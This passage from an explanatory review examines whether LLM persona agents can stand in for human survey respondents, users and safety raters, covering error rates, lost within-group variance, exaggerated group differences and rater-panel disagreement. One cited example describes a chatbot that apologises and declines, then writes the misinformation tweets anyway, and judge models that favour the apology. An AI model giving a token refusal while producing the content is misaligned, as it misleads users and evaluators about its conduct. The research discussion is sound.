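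Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. If a = 1.5 and b = 0, a user with θ = −1 notices the danger 18% of the time, and one with θ = 1 notices it 82% of the time. Suppose also, crudely, that everyone who left school early has θ = −1 and every graduate has θ = 1. Early leavers then miss the danger 82% of the time and graduates miss it 18% of the time, so if the groups are the same size, early leavers make 82% of all the errors.

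If we replace these users with persona agents that notice the error 95% of the time, whatever their description, the error rate falls to 5% in both groups. Each group then makes half of the errors, so the link between education and error disappears. A team that relied on these agents would think few users were in danger and would see no reason to write a warning with less educated users in mind.

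Easy questions could explain part of this. In the example, an agent that is right 95% of the time has an ability of about θ = 2. If a better-educated persona raised that ability by one point, the agent would be right 99% of the time, a gain of only 4 percentage points. The same increase, from θ = −1 to θ = 0, would raise a person's accuracy from 18% to 50%. So the personas in Suresh's experiment might have changed the ability of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without changing their perfect scores.

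Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, told 21 models to answer exam questions as a weak, average or strong student. Accuracy typically changed by less than 1%. The questions may have been too easy for a model like GPT-5, which got 94.6% on medical licensing questions without a persona and 93.9% as a weak student. However, results from weaker models make this explanation unlikely.

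But GPT-3.5 Turbo had plenty of room to get better or worse on an English reading test. It scored 63.2% without a persona, 62.8% as a weak student and 61.3% as a strong one. If the weak persona had lowered the model's ability by one point, its score on a typical question with a = 1.5 would have fallen to about 28%. The prompts included little detail about what a weak student is like, however, so these results only show the limits of brief instructions.

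### When the mistake is the thing to predict

Misinformation researchers often study people's errors. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used three surveys that asked people how far they believed false claims, such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals," and whether they would share them. Two surveys covered public health (486 respondents) and climate change (377) in the United States, and the third covered pandemic politics in South Korea (708). Choi and colleagues gave a range of models the respondents' profiles, which included demographics, attitudes, media habits and information about whom they talked to, and asked the models the same questions.

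The simulated answers followed the broad distribution of human answers, and had a moderate correlation with them. So the agents did not simply reject every false claim, as one might expect after the melting point of aluminium. The trouble was that their errors were too orderly. The profiles explained between 4% and 23% of the variation in people's answers, depending on the survey and question, but between 58% and 87% of the variation in simulated ones. Belief and sharing were also too closely linked:

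| Survey | Correlation between belief and sharing, people | Same correlation, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Some of this gap probably comes from the analysis. Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers for each profile before calculating these figures, which reduces noise. If a profile explained 50% of the variation in one model's answers and the rest were independent noise, it would explain about 91% of the variation in the average of ten such models. Each human answer came from one person on one occasion. The comparison therefore overstates how predictable a single stand-in is, but the direction of the gap agrees with the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès found in their persona agents.

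The agents also relied too much on the attitudes in the profile and too little on the social contacts. Among people, both helped to predict belief and sharing. In the simulated data, attitudes such as trust in science accounted for nearly all of the predictive power, and removing the information about social contacts made little or no difference. Choi and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning and the training data of an open model both often connected these attitudes with misinformation. They present this as a possible source of the distortion because they could not test whether it was the cause.

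Simulated users whose errors are too orderly can mislead a team as much as ones that make no errors. People share things they don't believe because they find them funny or want to show which side they are on. If simulated users share only what they believe, a label that corrects a false belief will also appear to stop the sharing. The twins in Peng and colleagues' experiment with headlines erred in this direction. A reminder about accuracy worked on them but had no reliable effect on the people.

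### Why a description of ignorance doesn't produce it

Adding a persona to the prompt doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about simulated students. A model can't "unknow" a method for solving a problem, so its expert knowledge still shapes its answers when it is prompted to act as a novice. Aher and colleagues give an example in which they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon. The girl in the story uses her fingers and toes to divide 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and gets 3,982 hours.

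Still, it's possible to know something without showing it. A novelist who knows the melting point of aluminium can write a character who doesn't. Models often fail to do the same, possibly because post-training, which includes alignment training, rewards correct answers, while a prompt to answer as a struggling student requires incorrect ones. Suresh and Li and colleagues both favour an explanation of this kind.

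The evidence for it is mostly indirect. Davinci, which had no alignment training, gave less accurate answers than its successors, and the most capable models in Balog and Bakken's study were among the least realistic at playing pupils. But newer models usually differ from older ones in both knowledge and post-training, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two. A better test would compare a model before and after post-training, using only questions that both versions can answer when they aren't playing a role.

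Even a model with no bias towards correct answers would have to predict what its persona doesn't know, and its own performance is a poor guide. Li and colleagues found that more than 90% of the models could answer 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students. When the models were given the correct answers and estimated difficulty directly, their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the difficulty for students. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44. The estimates therefore reflect some of what people find hard, but not enough to choose a realistic set of mistakes.

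The type of mistake matters as well as the number. *StudentSim* (2026) cites evidence that simulated students differ from real ones in both how many problems they solve and the kinds of errors they make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of bugs in programs written by GPT-4 and by students. Without guidance, GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of bugs. The mix became realistic when the prompt described the common errors and how often they occur.

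In that case, the model could make human-like mistakes, but somebody had to supply a list of which ones to make, and such a list depends on data from real students. A team with a new medical chatbot may have no record of what its users wrongly believe about painkillers, and would have to study some of those users before it could write a list.

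## Stand-ins that answer too close to the average

Most survey questions ask for opinions, which have no correct answer for a model to know. Stand-ins still tend to make a similar error on these questions, by giving the answer typical of the kind of person described. Pew Research Center, summarising the research, says that AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. Estimates can do both by exaggerating the differences between groups and understating the differences within them.

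### Variation between and within profiles

Let X be the profile in a persona prompt and Y the answer to a question. The variance of people's answers has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The first term is the variance between profiles, or how much the average answer differs from one profile to another. The second is the variance within profiles, or how much people with the same profile disagree.

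Suppose a survey asks people to rate their trust in others from 0 to 10, and the respondents fit only two profiles, villagers and city dwellers, in equal numbers. Villagers average 4 and city dwellers 6, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The variance is 1 between profiles and 4 within them, so the profile explains 20% of the total variance of 5.

A stand-in that returns the average answer for its profile gives 4 for every villager and 6 for every city dweller. The overall average and the gap between the groups are right, but the variance falls from 5 to 1, and the profile now explains all of it. No stand-in scores above 8, although about 9% of the real people do if the answers within each group follow a bell curve.

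Exaggerating the gap between the groups can hide this loss. If the stand-ins give 2.8 for every villager and 7.2 for every city dweller, their variance is 4.84. The variance ratio, which is the variance of stand-in answers divided by that of human answers, is then 0.97. This is almost a perfect 1, even though the villagers all still agree with one another and the gap has more than doubled.

Scores for individual accuracy don't reveal the problem either, because they favour central answers. Always guessing the average, 4, gives a mean squared error of 4. Guessing another random villager's answer gives 8, because both villagers' answers vary around the average. A stand-in that behaved exactly like a villager would therefore score worse than one that always answered 4.

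Low variance also misleads researchers who use stand-ins to plan a study. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16σ²/δ² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ. With the human variance of 5, detecting a difference of half a point takes about 320 people per group. A researcher who relied on stand-ins with a variance of 1 would calculate that 64 are enough. Stand-ins that avoid the ends of the scale, as those in the work questionnaires did, also make the required sample look too small.

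### Fourteen thousand matched respondents

Suchecki and Florès measured both parts of the variance in a study of persona agents built from European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile had 31 attributes: the country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and 21 ratings of personal values such as following rules or caring for nature. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions for each person, in separate calls. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, but the results give little support for replacing individual respondents with them.

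To find out how much the profile explained, Suchecki and Florès predicted the answers from the 31 attributes with a ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting. They tested it only on respondents left out of the fitting. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, with the variances as fractions of the human variance.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
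|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained share of own variance | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Correlation with the matched person | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Effective dimensions of the answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

For a single question, dividing the explained variance by the explained share gives the total variance. Dividing the averages gives about 0.89 for Gemini (0.617/0.695) and about 0.64 for GPT-5-mini (0.468/0.731). The totals in the table are slightly lower because dividing the averages gives a different result from dividing question by question and then averaging.

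Gemini's answers varied nearly as much as people's, but mostly because of the profile. The profile produced about three times as much variation as it did among people, while the unexplained variation was less than a third of the human amount. This is close to the case of the villagers at 2.8 and the city dwellers at 7.2. GPT-5-mini also lost much of its total variance.

A perfectly human-like stand-in would have had an even lower correlation with the matched person than the models did. Two people with the same profile share only what the profile explains, so their answers should correlate at about 0.19 if the regression captured all of that. The regression's own predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.44. The models fall between these figures, so they predict a person's answers better than another person with the same profile would, but worse than a simple regression fitted to human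 answers. The better evidence that the models lack human variety is that the profile left so little of the variance in their answers unexplained.

The answers were also more closely related to one another. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the 15 questions. It equals 15 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. It can also be written as 225/(15 + 210r²), where r² is the average squared correlation between two different questions. Solving for r gives a typical correlation of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. Somebody who knows a stand-in's view on climate change can therefore guess its view on immigration more easily than they could a person's.

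One likely reason is that the models used the same few values to answer many questions. Personal values accounted for 37% of the variation the profile explained in people's answers, 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. The models relied most on values that resembled the question. For example, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the explained variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility to reduce climate change, but only 25% in people's own answers, where country accounted for more.

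### How much of the missing variation is noise

Some of the unexplained human variance is noise, and a stand-in without it could measure opinion better. Suchecki and Florès calculated that noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in a typical human answer to account for the gap in predictability between people and GPT-5-mini.

The real share is probably much lower. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) analysed data from about 2,000 Americans who had answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Noise made up 39% of the variance in their answers to a question, and the rest was stable. If the European answers were equally stable, the unexplained 0.808 would consist of about 0.39 of noise and 0.42 of lasting differences between people with the same profile. The surveys asked different questions, so this split is only a rough guide.

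Running the model repeatedly doesn't restore the lasting differences. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer every question three times for 1,000 of the profiles. The variance between runs was 9.8% of the human variance, or 12% of the unexplained part of the human variance. It behaves like noise, since an unusual answer in one run needn't recur in the next.

Shorter descriptions made the answers more alike. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three attributes that had mattered most for each question, the variation in answers due to the profile fell by about half. The share of GPT-5-mini's answers that went to the most common option rose from 45% to 55%. The diversity of a real population doesn't depend on how much a researcher knows about its members.

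### Wrong averages and excessive spread

The models' answers stayed close to an average that was often wrong. Averaged over the questions, Gemini's mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.44 standard deviations, and GPT-5-mini's by 0.50. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" in politics for 89% of the respondents, but only 33% of them gave that answer themselves. One person in five said they were not at all interested, compared with about one in a thousand stand-ins.

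Because of these shifts, the models' raw answers were about as far from the expected human answer as real people's were. The mean squared distance was 0.81 for people, 0.83 for Gemini and 0.77 for GPT-5-mini. The models came clearly closer only after Suchecki and Florès subtracted the average shift for each question, which brought the distance down to 0.59 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-5-mini. The models' answers therefore stayed close to the models' own typical answer rather than to the expected human one.

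However, Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's did on two. One of these questions was whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. On that question, the profile alone produced variance in GPT-5-mini's answers equal to 1.22 times the total human variance, while it explained 23% of the variance among people. About two-thirds of the variance the profile produced in the model's answers came from how much the person described valued following rules. Presumably, many people who value rules think other values are more important for children to learn.

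So "too central" describes stand-ins that share a profile. Across a whole sample, their answers can be too spread out.

### Simple rules that predict as well

If a stand-in mostly returns typical answers, a rule that looks up the typical answer should do about as well. Ahn and colleagues tested a rule that ignores who the person is and predicts other people's average answer to the question. They compared it with language-model predictions for four sets of human data. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the last column divides the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the human answers.

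| Human data | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, question average | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' experiments with digital twins | 75.8 | 76.9 | 0.63 |
| Earlier surveys of the same pool of people | 72.7 | 75.6 | 0.58 |
| Political attitudes, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 0.99 |
| Held-out social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 0.49 |

The question average was the better predictor in all four. Ahn and colleagues call such models item-mean surrogates because much of their accuracy comes from predicting how people in general answer an item (a survey question). The models' predictions captured some differences between individuals, but accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation around the question averages.

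The political data are an exception to the narrow spread. Their predictions varied as much as the human answers but were still less accurate than the question average. They covered only four questions and came from GPT-3, which Argyle and colleagues had used before chat training became standard.

This rule has the advantage of using human answers to the same question, which a team asking a new question would not have. The models came within three points of the rule without seeing any of those answers, though the model for the social science experiments had been trained on other experiments of the same kind. The models therefore forecast averages fairly well, but this result is little evidence of whether they can represent individuals.

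People's repeated answers show that the model missed most of the question-specific differences between them. Stable differences made up 61% of the variance. Of those 61 percentage points, 6 came from a general tendency to give high or low answers, and 55 were specific to particular questions, as when a cautious saver loves mountaineering. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

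Fuller profiles helped only a little, as Peng and colleagues had also found. In their data, the share of variation explained rose from 0.1% with an empty profile to 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier answers. Even a regression that also learned from other people's answers to the new questions reached only 9%.

A wider spread also doesn't recover the differences between individuals. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, so a team that checked only the variance would have preferred the fine-tuned model. But the share of variance it recovered from question-specific differences fell from 4.3% to 1.7%, and the typical error in its estimates of the question averages rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

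A slightly more informed rule predicts that each person will give the most common answer among people with similar demographics. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built a lookup table that does this and compared it with two Claude and two Llama models on respondents left out of the table. For American social attitudes, the table was right 59% of the time, the models between 50% and 59%, and a logistic regression 62%. On the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries and often used ten-point scales, the table was right 39% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 25% of the time when asked for a single answer.

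The table also had a smaller average error than the models, so its lead in exact accuracy can't be explained by the models often missing by one point on the ten-point scale.

### Options that nobody chooses

The loss of variety is easiest to see when no stand-in picks an option. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gave "select all that apply" questions to panels of up to 500 persona agents, each described by four demographic attributes. In the three surveys that matched the panels best, 66 of 128 options received no votes, counting each option once per model. For two of the five models asked about life events, no persona reported visiting an emergency room, although 22% of the Americans surveyed did.

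Many of the 500 agents had identical descriptions, so a panel contained as few as 57 different prompts. But even if only 57 independent respondents each had a 22% chance of choosing an option, the chance that none of them would choose it is less than one in a million. When Doudkin asked for the probability of each option instead, no option disappeared, partly because a model seldom gives a probability of exactly zero.

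Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports similar gaps for ordinary single-answer questions. A language model used the demographic traits of each person in a survey of American adults to predict that person's answers. When asked how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market, 43% of people chose "somewhat important", compared with 100% of stand-ins. A quarter of the people said they unplugged from all their devices every day and 16% said they never did, but no stand-in gave either answer.

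Verasight sells human survey samples, so it benefits when synthetic ones do badly. Doudkin declares a commercial interest in synthetic panels. Both found the same kind of failure despite their opposite interests, so commercial bias is less likely to explain either result.

As in the vaccine study, a model that always gives the most likely answer may never choose some options. It can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 55% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates agree with a statement. If each stand-in gives the most likely answer for its group, all the graduate stand-ins agree and none of the others do, so a 10-point gap becomes a 100-point gap.

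Something close to this happened when Verasight asked how often it had been easy to get healthcare. Among people with incomes under $50,000, 73% answered "always" or "usually", compared with 84% of those with incomes above $150,000. The figures for their stand-ins were 0% and 96%.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

Chen and colleagues measured such exaggeration with η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in answers that group membership explains. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the share was about 10% among people and 60% to 69% in the models.

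These comparisons overstate the typical gap. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys, but the models' figures from only about 100 respondents per question. Groups in a sample that small differ by chance, so with seven political groups, η² would average 6/99, or about 6%, even if politics had no connection with the answers. That is far too small to explain the 67%. But the median excess was only 3 to 10 percentage points in the American data, so the evidence that models exaggerate nearly every group difference is weaker than the evidence for the largest examples.

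Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration when they asked the models for probabilities instead of a single answer. This suggests that the models exaggerate partly because they overestimate how much a group's members have in common, and not only because they choose the most likely option.

Party loyalty seems particularly prone to this. In a working draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the models relied heavily on the respondent's party. The models did much worse on uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans, for whom a stereotype based on party conflicts with one based on race. Companies often promote synthetic samples as a way to reach such rare groups. Changing the order of the facts in the profile could also shift the overall estimates by ten points or more.

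### Where central answers are useful

Leaving out the variation within profiles helps when estimating an average. In the trust example, the average of 100 randomly chosen people has a standard error of 0.22, while the average of 100 stand-ins that return the correct expected answers has a standard error of 0.10. The stand-ins would give the same precision with a fifth of the sample. But this works only if their averages aren't shifted from those of real people.

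Rankings are less affected by these errors, since a shift that is equal across groups leaves their order unchanged. On life satisfaction, Suchecki and Florès found that the models' answers correlated with the expected human answers at 0.82 and 0.84. They also cite a study of 57 surveys about personal-care products, carried out with the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive. Language models ranked the products by how likely people were to buy them, with about 90% of the reliability of a repeated human survey. Suchecki and Florès consider stand-ins suitable for exploring which way opinion leans and comparing broad segments of a population.

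Whether central answers are good enough can depend on the question. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished 2010 experiment in which 52 young Koreans saw 12 promotions for instant noodles. The best model predicted the brands' shares under each promotion very well, with a correlation of 0.96, helped by prompts that included each person's usual brand preferences. But for the number of packs people would buy, predicting the same overall distribution for every promotion came closer to the human distribution than any model did. The best model was more than twice as far away. A shop could perhaps use these stand-ins to decide which brand to promote, but not how many packs to stock.

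Even the averages are less dependable on unfamiliar questions. In another Verasight report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found simulated results within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and on voting for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. The models may have done well on the familiar questions because their training data included many published polls about them. If so, they would be least reliable where a team most needs a new survey.

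A team that wants only an average may not need persona agents. Doudkin asked the same models directly what percentage of the population would choose each option, without describing any respondents. These estimates were off by an average of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the panels of persona agents that selected options, and they were more accurate in all nine comparisons. Averaging the persona agents' probabilities reduced the error slightly further, to 5.3 points, after Doudkin adjusted the probabilities to respect the limit on how many options people could choose.

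The descriptions should matter more when the aim is to learn about a particular group. Doudkin tested this with three demographic groups whose results were unpublished. Using the national percentages as the estimate for each group gave an average error of 7.0 points, and neither the panels nor the direct question did better. In a later exploratory analysis of 30 groups, the persona agents' probabilities were still less accurate than the national figures. But they tended to show correctly which groups were above or below average on an option, so they were of some use for ranking the groups.

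## Panels of simulated raters in safety evaluations

Teams that test a chatbot usually reduce a rater panel's votes to one majority label per reply. But the votes also show what share of raters object, which gives a rough forecast of the share of users who would object. If the team knows who its raters are, it can also see whether the objections come mainly from one group. A panel of persona agents can get the majority label right and still be wrong about how many raters object and which groups they belong to.

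### What the DICES raters disagreed about

DICES has enough raters per conversation to measure all of this. The 104 people whom Aroyo and colleagues kept rated conversations "safe" just over 60% of the time, "unsafe" 33% and "unsure" 6%. These shares and the alpha of 0.24 mentioned earlier imply that two raters picked at random would disagree on roughly a third or more of the conversations.

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares crowd and expert safety labels for 350 conversations. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert's on 34% of them. The expert called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the majority called safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. The paper proposes using the crowd's disagreement as information instead of trying to remove it.

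Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Oesterling and colleagues fitted their readable rules to the majority label within each group and looked for rules that one group followed and another didn't. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot later replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, but those with no more than a high-school education did not. There were only 36 Millennials and 31 older raters, so a gap on a single conversation could be due to chance. Still, most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe but the whole panel called safe, and a majority vote across the panel discards those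 objections.

### Ten people and ten agents

Suppose each person has a 30% chance of calling a certain reply unsafe. The chance that at least one of ten people objects is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Ten persona agents that all return the majority view produce no objections at all. How much this matters depends on the team's rule for blocking a reply:

| The team blocks the reply if | Chance with ten people | Chance with ten agents |
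|---|---|---|
| more than half object | 5% | 0% |
| at least three object | 62% | 0% |
| at least two object | 85% | 0% |
| anyone objects | 97% | 0% |

The agents barely change the outcome of a majority vote, and they can be more dependable than a human panel when a reply is closely contested. If 60% of people would object to a reply, the ten agents block it every time, while ten people produce a majority against it only 63% of the time.

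Every rule that counts minority objections fails, and so does comparing two chatbots by their average rate of objections. If 10% of people object to each of the first chatbot's replies and 40% to each of the second's, the agents object to neither, and the team concludes that the two are equally safe.

Now suppose the panel has five members from each of two groups, and that 60% of the first group would object but nobody in the second would. The average is still 30%. A majority of the whole panel can never object, but a rule that blocks a reply when a majority of either group objects would block this one 68% of the time. If persona agents returned the majority view of their own group, all five in the first group would object, and the rule would always block the reply. This approach requires models to predict which groups object to what, and it helps only with disagreement between groups.

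A team could also skip the agents, ask a model what share of people would object, and use that share to calculate the chance of at least one objection. An estimate of 30% gives the correct 97%, but an estimate of 10% gives only 65%.

### The case for replacing raters

The case for replacing human raters with models is strongest when the team needs only a majority label. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had five models rate the DICES conversations and compared their ratings with the share of people who had called each conversation unsafe. GPT-4's yes/no ratings correlated at 0.59 with that share, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater, and GPT-4 did better than about four-fifths of the individual raters. The average of three randomly chosen people had a higher correlation, at 0.72.

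More recent checks also find high agreement. *MME-Safety* (2026) reports that GPT-4o matched the majority of human raters on 94% of labels for the severity of harm and, on average, 92% of labels for model replies. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports lower but still substantial agreement between GPT-4o and people in South Asian languages (kappa of 0.64), and many disagreements were over borderline cases. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that models were also more consistent with one another than people were on harmful posts about US elections.

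Amin, Tian and colleagues (*From Fallback to Frontline*, 2026) extend the case from the majority label to the share of people who object. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, then compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of that group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. Since most rating tasks use three to five raters, this is a serious argument for replacing human raters with models.

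Matching a small panel is also a low bar. If 30% of people object, a panel's estimate of that share has a typical error of 26 points with three people and 20 points with five, so a model that is off by 20 points does as well as five raters. Ten people reduce the typical error to 14 points and a hundred reduce it to 5, but asking the model a hundred times hardly helps. Amin and colleagues also expect people to keep their advantage over models for small or very specific groups.

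A method that predicts the majority label well may predict disagreement less well. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of questioning models about hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Asking for the share of people who would apply a label gave better estimates of disagreement, while asking ten times for the most likely human label gave better majority labels. On hateful posts where at least a third of the raters had dissented, the estimated shares were still off by 21 to 23 percentage points, averaged over models of different sizes.

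Reasoning models did worse than ordinary chat models on such contested items, and making them reason for longer didn't help. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model diverged. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the written guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the chat model accounted for people's different backgrounds. Amin and colleagues saw a similar shift from predicting people's judgements to applying a rubric. The reasoning models that Ni and colleagues tested were from DeepSeek's R1 series and are now old, but the explanation is plausible for any model trained mainly on problems with one right answer.

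The case for replacement also leaves out how a model departs from the majority. GPT-4 disagreed with the majority on 48 of the 350 DICES conversations. It called 27 of them safe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It called the other 21 unsafe, and in 15 of these the chatbot had made a biased remark that people didn't mind, such as a positive stereotype, or had failed to condemn a hateful one. Random noise in the human ratings can't explain this pattern, because the averages of two random halves of the panel had a correlation of 0.95. GPT-4's ratings reflected a somewhat different policy, which a panel of ten GPT-4 agents would probably share.

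A formal replacement test can also miss the loss of minority views. In simulations for *AltRA-Test* (2026), a model that judged like the larger group of raters usually passed. When the larger group dominated, a model that judged like the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer random errors than people.

### How models use the rating scale

The percentage of matching labels doesn't show whether a model is stricter than people in general or only on certain questions. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separated the two with Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing. They used a collection of social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide, and one asked directly whether it was hate speech. The model for the answers is

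log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k,

where P_k is the probability of rating k and P_{k−1} that of the next less hateful rating. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ how much it takes to earn a high rating on this question, and τ_k how hard it is to move up to rating k. The remaining term, α, is the rater's "severity". The name is confusing, because a rater with high severity needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful and so flags *fewer* comments.

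Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answer the same questions. All nine had lower severity than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. Across a set of 33 models, severity rose with general capability (correlation 0.52). More capable models therefore tended to flag comments less readily, which probably brings them closer to people, though capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in severity.

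The models also departed from people on particular questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' answers alone, eight of the ten questions kept their order relative to one another, but two changed rank. "Hate speech" was easier to endorse than on the human scale, and "dehumanizes" was harder. Compared with their own general tendency, all nine models applied the label "hate speech" too readily, and most were too slow to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Raising the threshold for every question would therefore still leave too many verdicts of hate speech and too few of dehumanization or calls for violence or genocide. From the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models take the extreme questions literally but apply the general label broadly.

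The models' scale and the human scale ranked the comments almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92, so a team that wants to review the most hateful comments first could use either.

The models' ratings also depended on which group a comment attacked. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and they mostly flagged comments about gay people less readily. Asking the questions in reverse order raised the severity of the four least capable models. For one of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a comment with a 50% chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring ratings would have only about a 35% chance after the reversal.

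### Disagreement among models

If ten agents built on one model agree too much, a team could mix several models, but such a panel would often be split. Oesterling and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o and three of Alibaba's Qwen on BeaverTails, a large collection of prompts and replies with safety labels. The five models often disagreed about drugs and weapons, as noted earlier, and even models from the same developer disagreed with each other.

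The models' disagreement resembles human disagreement only in amount. The models had no detailed definition of "unsafe", so each may have interpreted the word differently, and no evidence links their objections to the replies that divide people. Researchers can also create disagreement deliberately. Oesterling and colleagues instructed one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the labels differed accordingly. But researchers can write such instructions only for objections they already know about.

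Benchmark builders often discard items on which models disagree. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had five models label prompts and replies in 13 language settings, and kept an item only if at least four agreed. If each model independently had a 30% chance of objecting to an item, this filter would discard it 44% of the time, while it would almost never discard an item that every model finds harmless. The filter suits the paper's purpose of checking items against written rules, but it removes many of the cases on which people might disagree. Even after this filtering, when ten people rated each item in a sample from the finished benchmark, their answers matched the models' labels only 81.6% of the time.

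Models can also agree for a bad reason. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models to choose the safer of two replies. In one test, the correct verdict was a tie because the replies were identical, except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond. For example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the chatbot apologises, declines and then writes the tweets anyway. Across all the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version 97 percentage points more often than the original.

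With replies from two different chatbots, adding an apology to one reply changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rates by 15 points on average. Swapping the order of the replies changed Claude 3 Haiku's by 29 points. The judges agreed with a majority of three people on 62% to 71% of the pairs, and those that agreed more often were not reliably harder to mislead. A jury of three models with different weaknesses did better than most single judges but was still sensitive to apologies and order. These models are several generations old, so current judges may react less strongly. Nobody showed the altered replies to people, who might also give credit for an apology. But ten persona agents running on a model with this weakness would all tend to make the same mistake, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it is.

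### Personas and the groups they stand for

Persona agents could still restore the missing objections if a description made a model judge like the people it describes. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 models and human ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They left out the DICES safety ratings because the three-way answers and age groups in that dataset didn't fit the design, so the evidence is about related judgements rather than safety ratings. For each text, they compared the model's probabilities for the five answer options with the ratings of the matching human group.

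Without a description, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Among models without chat training, the gap between White and Black raters was equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings by one step on the scale. In chat models it was about half as large. Adding a description tended to move the models towards majority groups and away from the minority groups it was supposed to help, most of all on offensiveness. The descriptions seemed to have little effect on chat models when averaged over all groups, because the gains and losses cancelled out, so a team that checked only the average would have missed these shifts.

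One comment in the data attacks religious politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When prompted to judge as a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Four women are too few to establish what women think of the comment, but the model's predicted ratings varied much less than theirs, as expected from over-determination.

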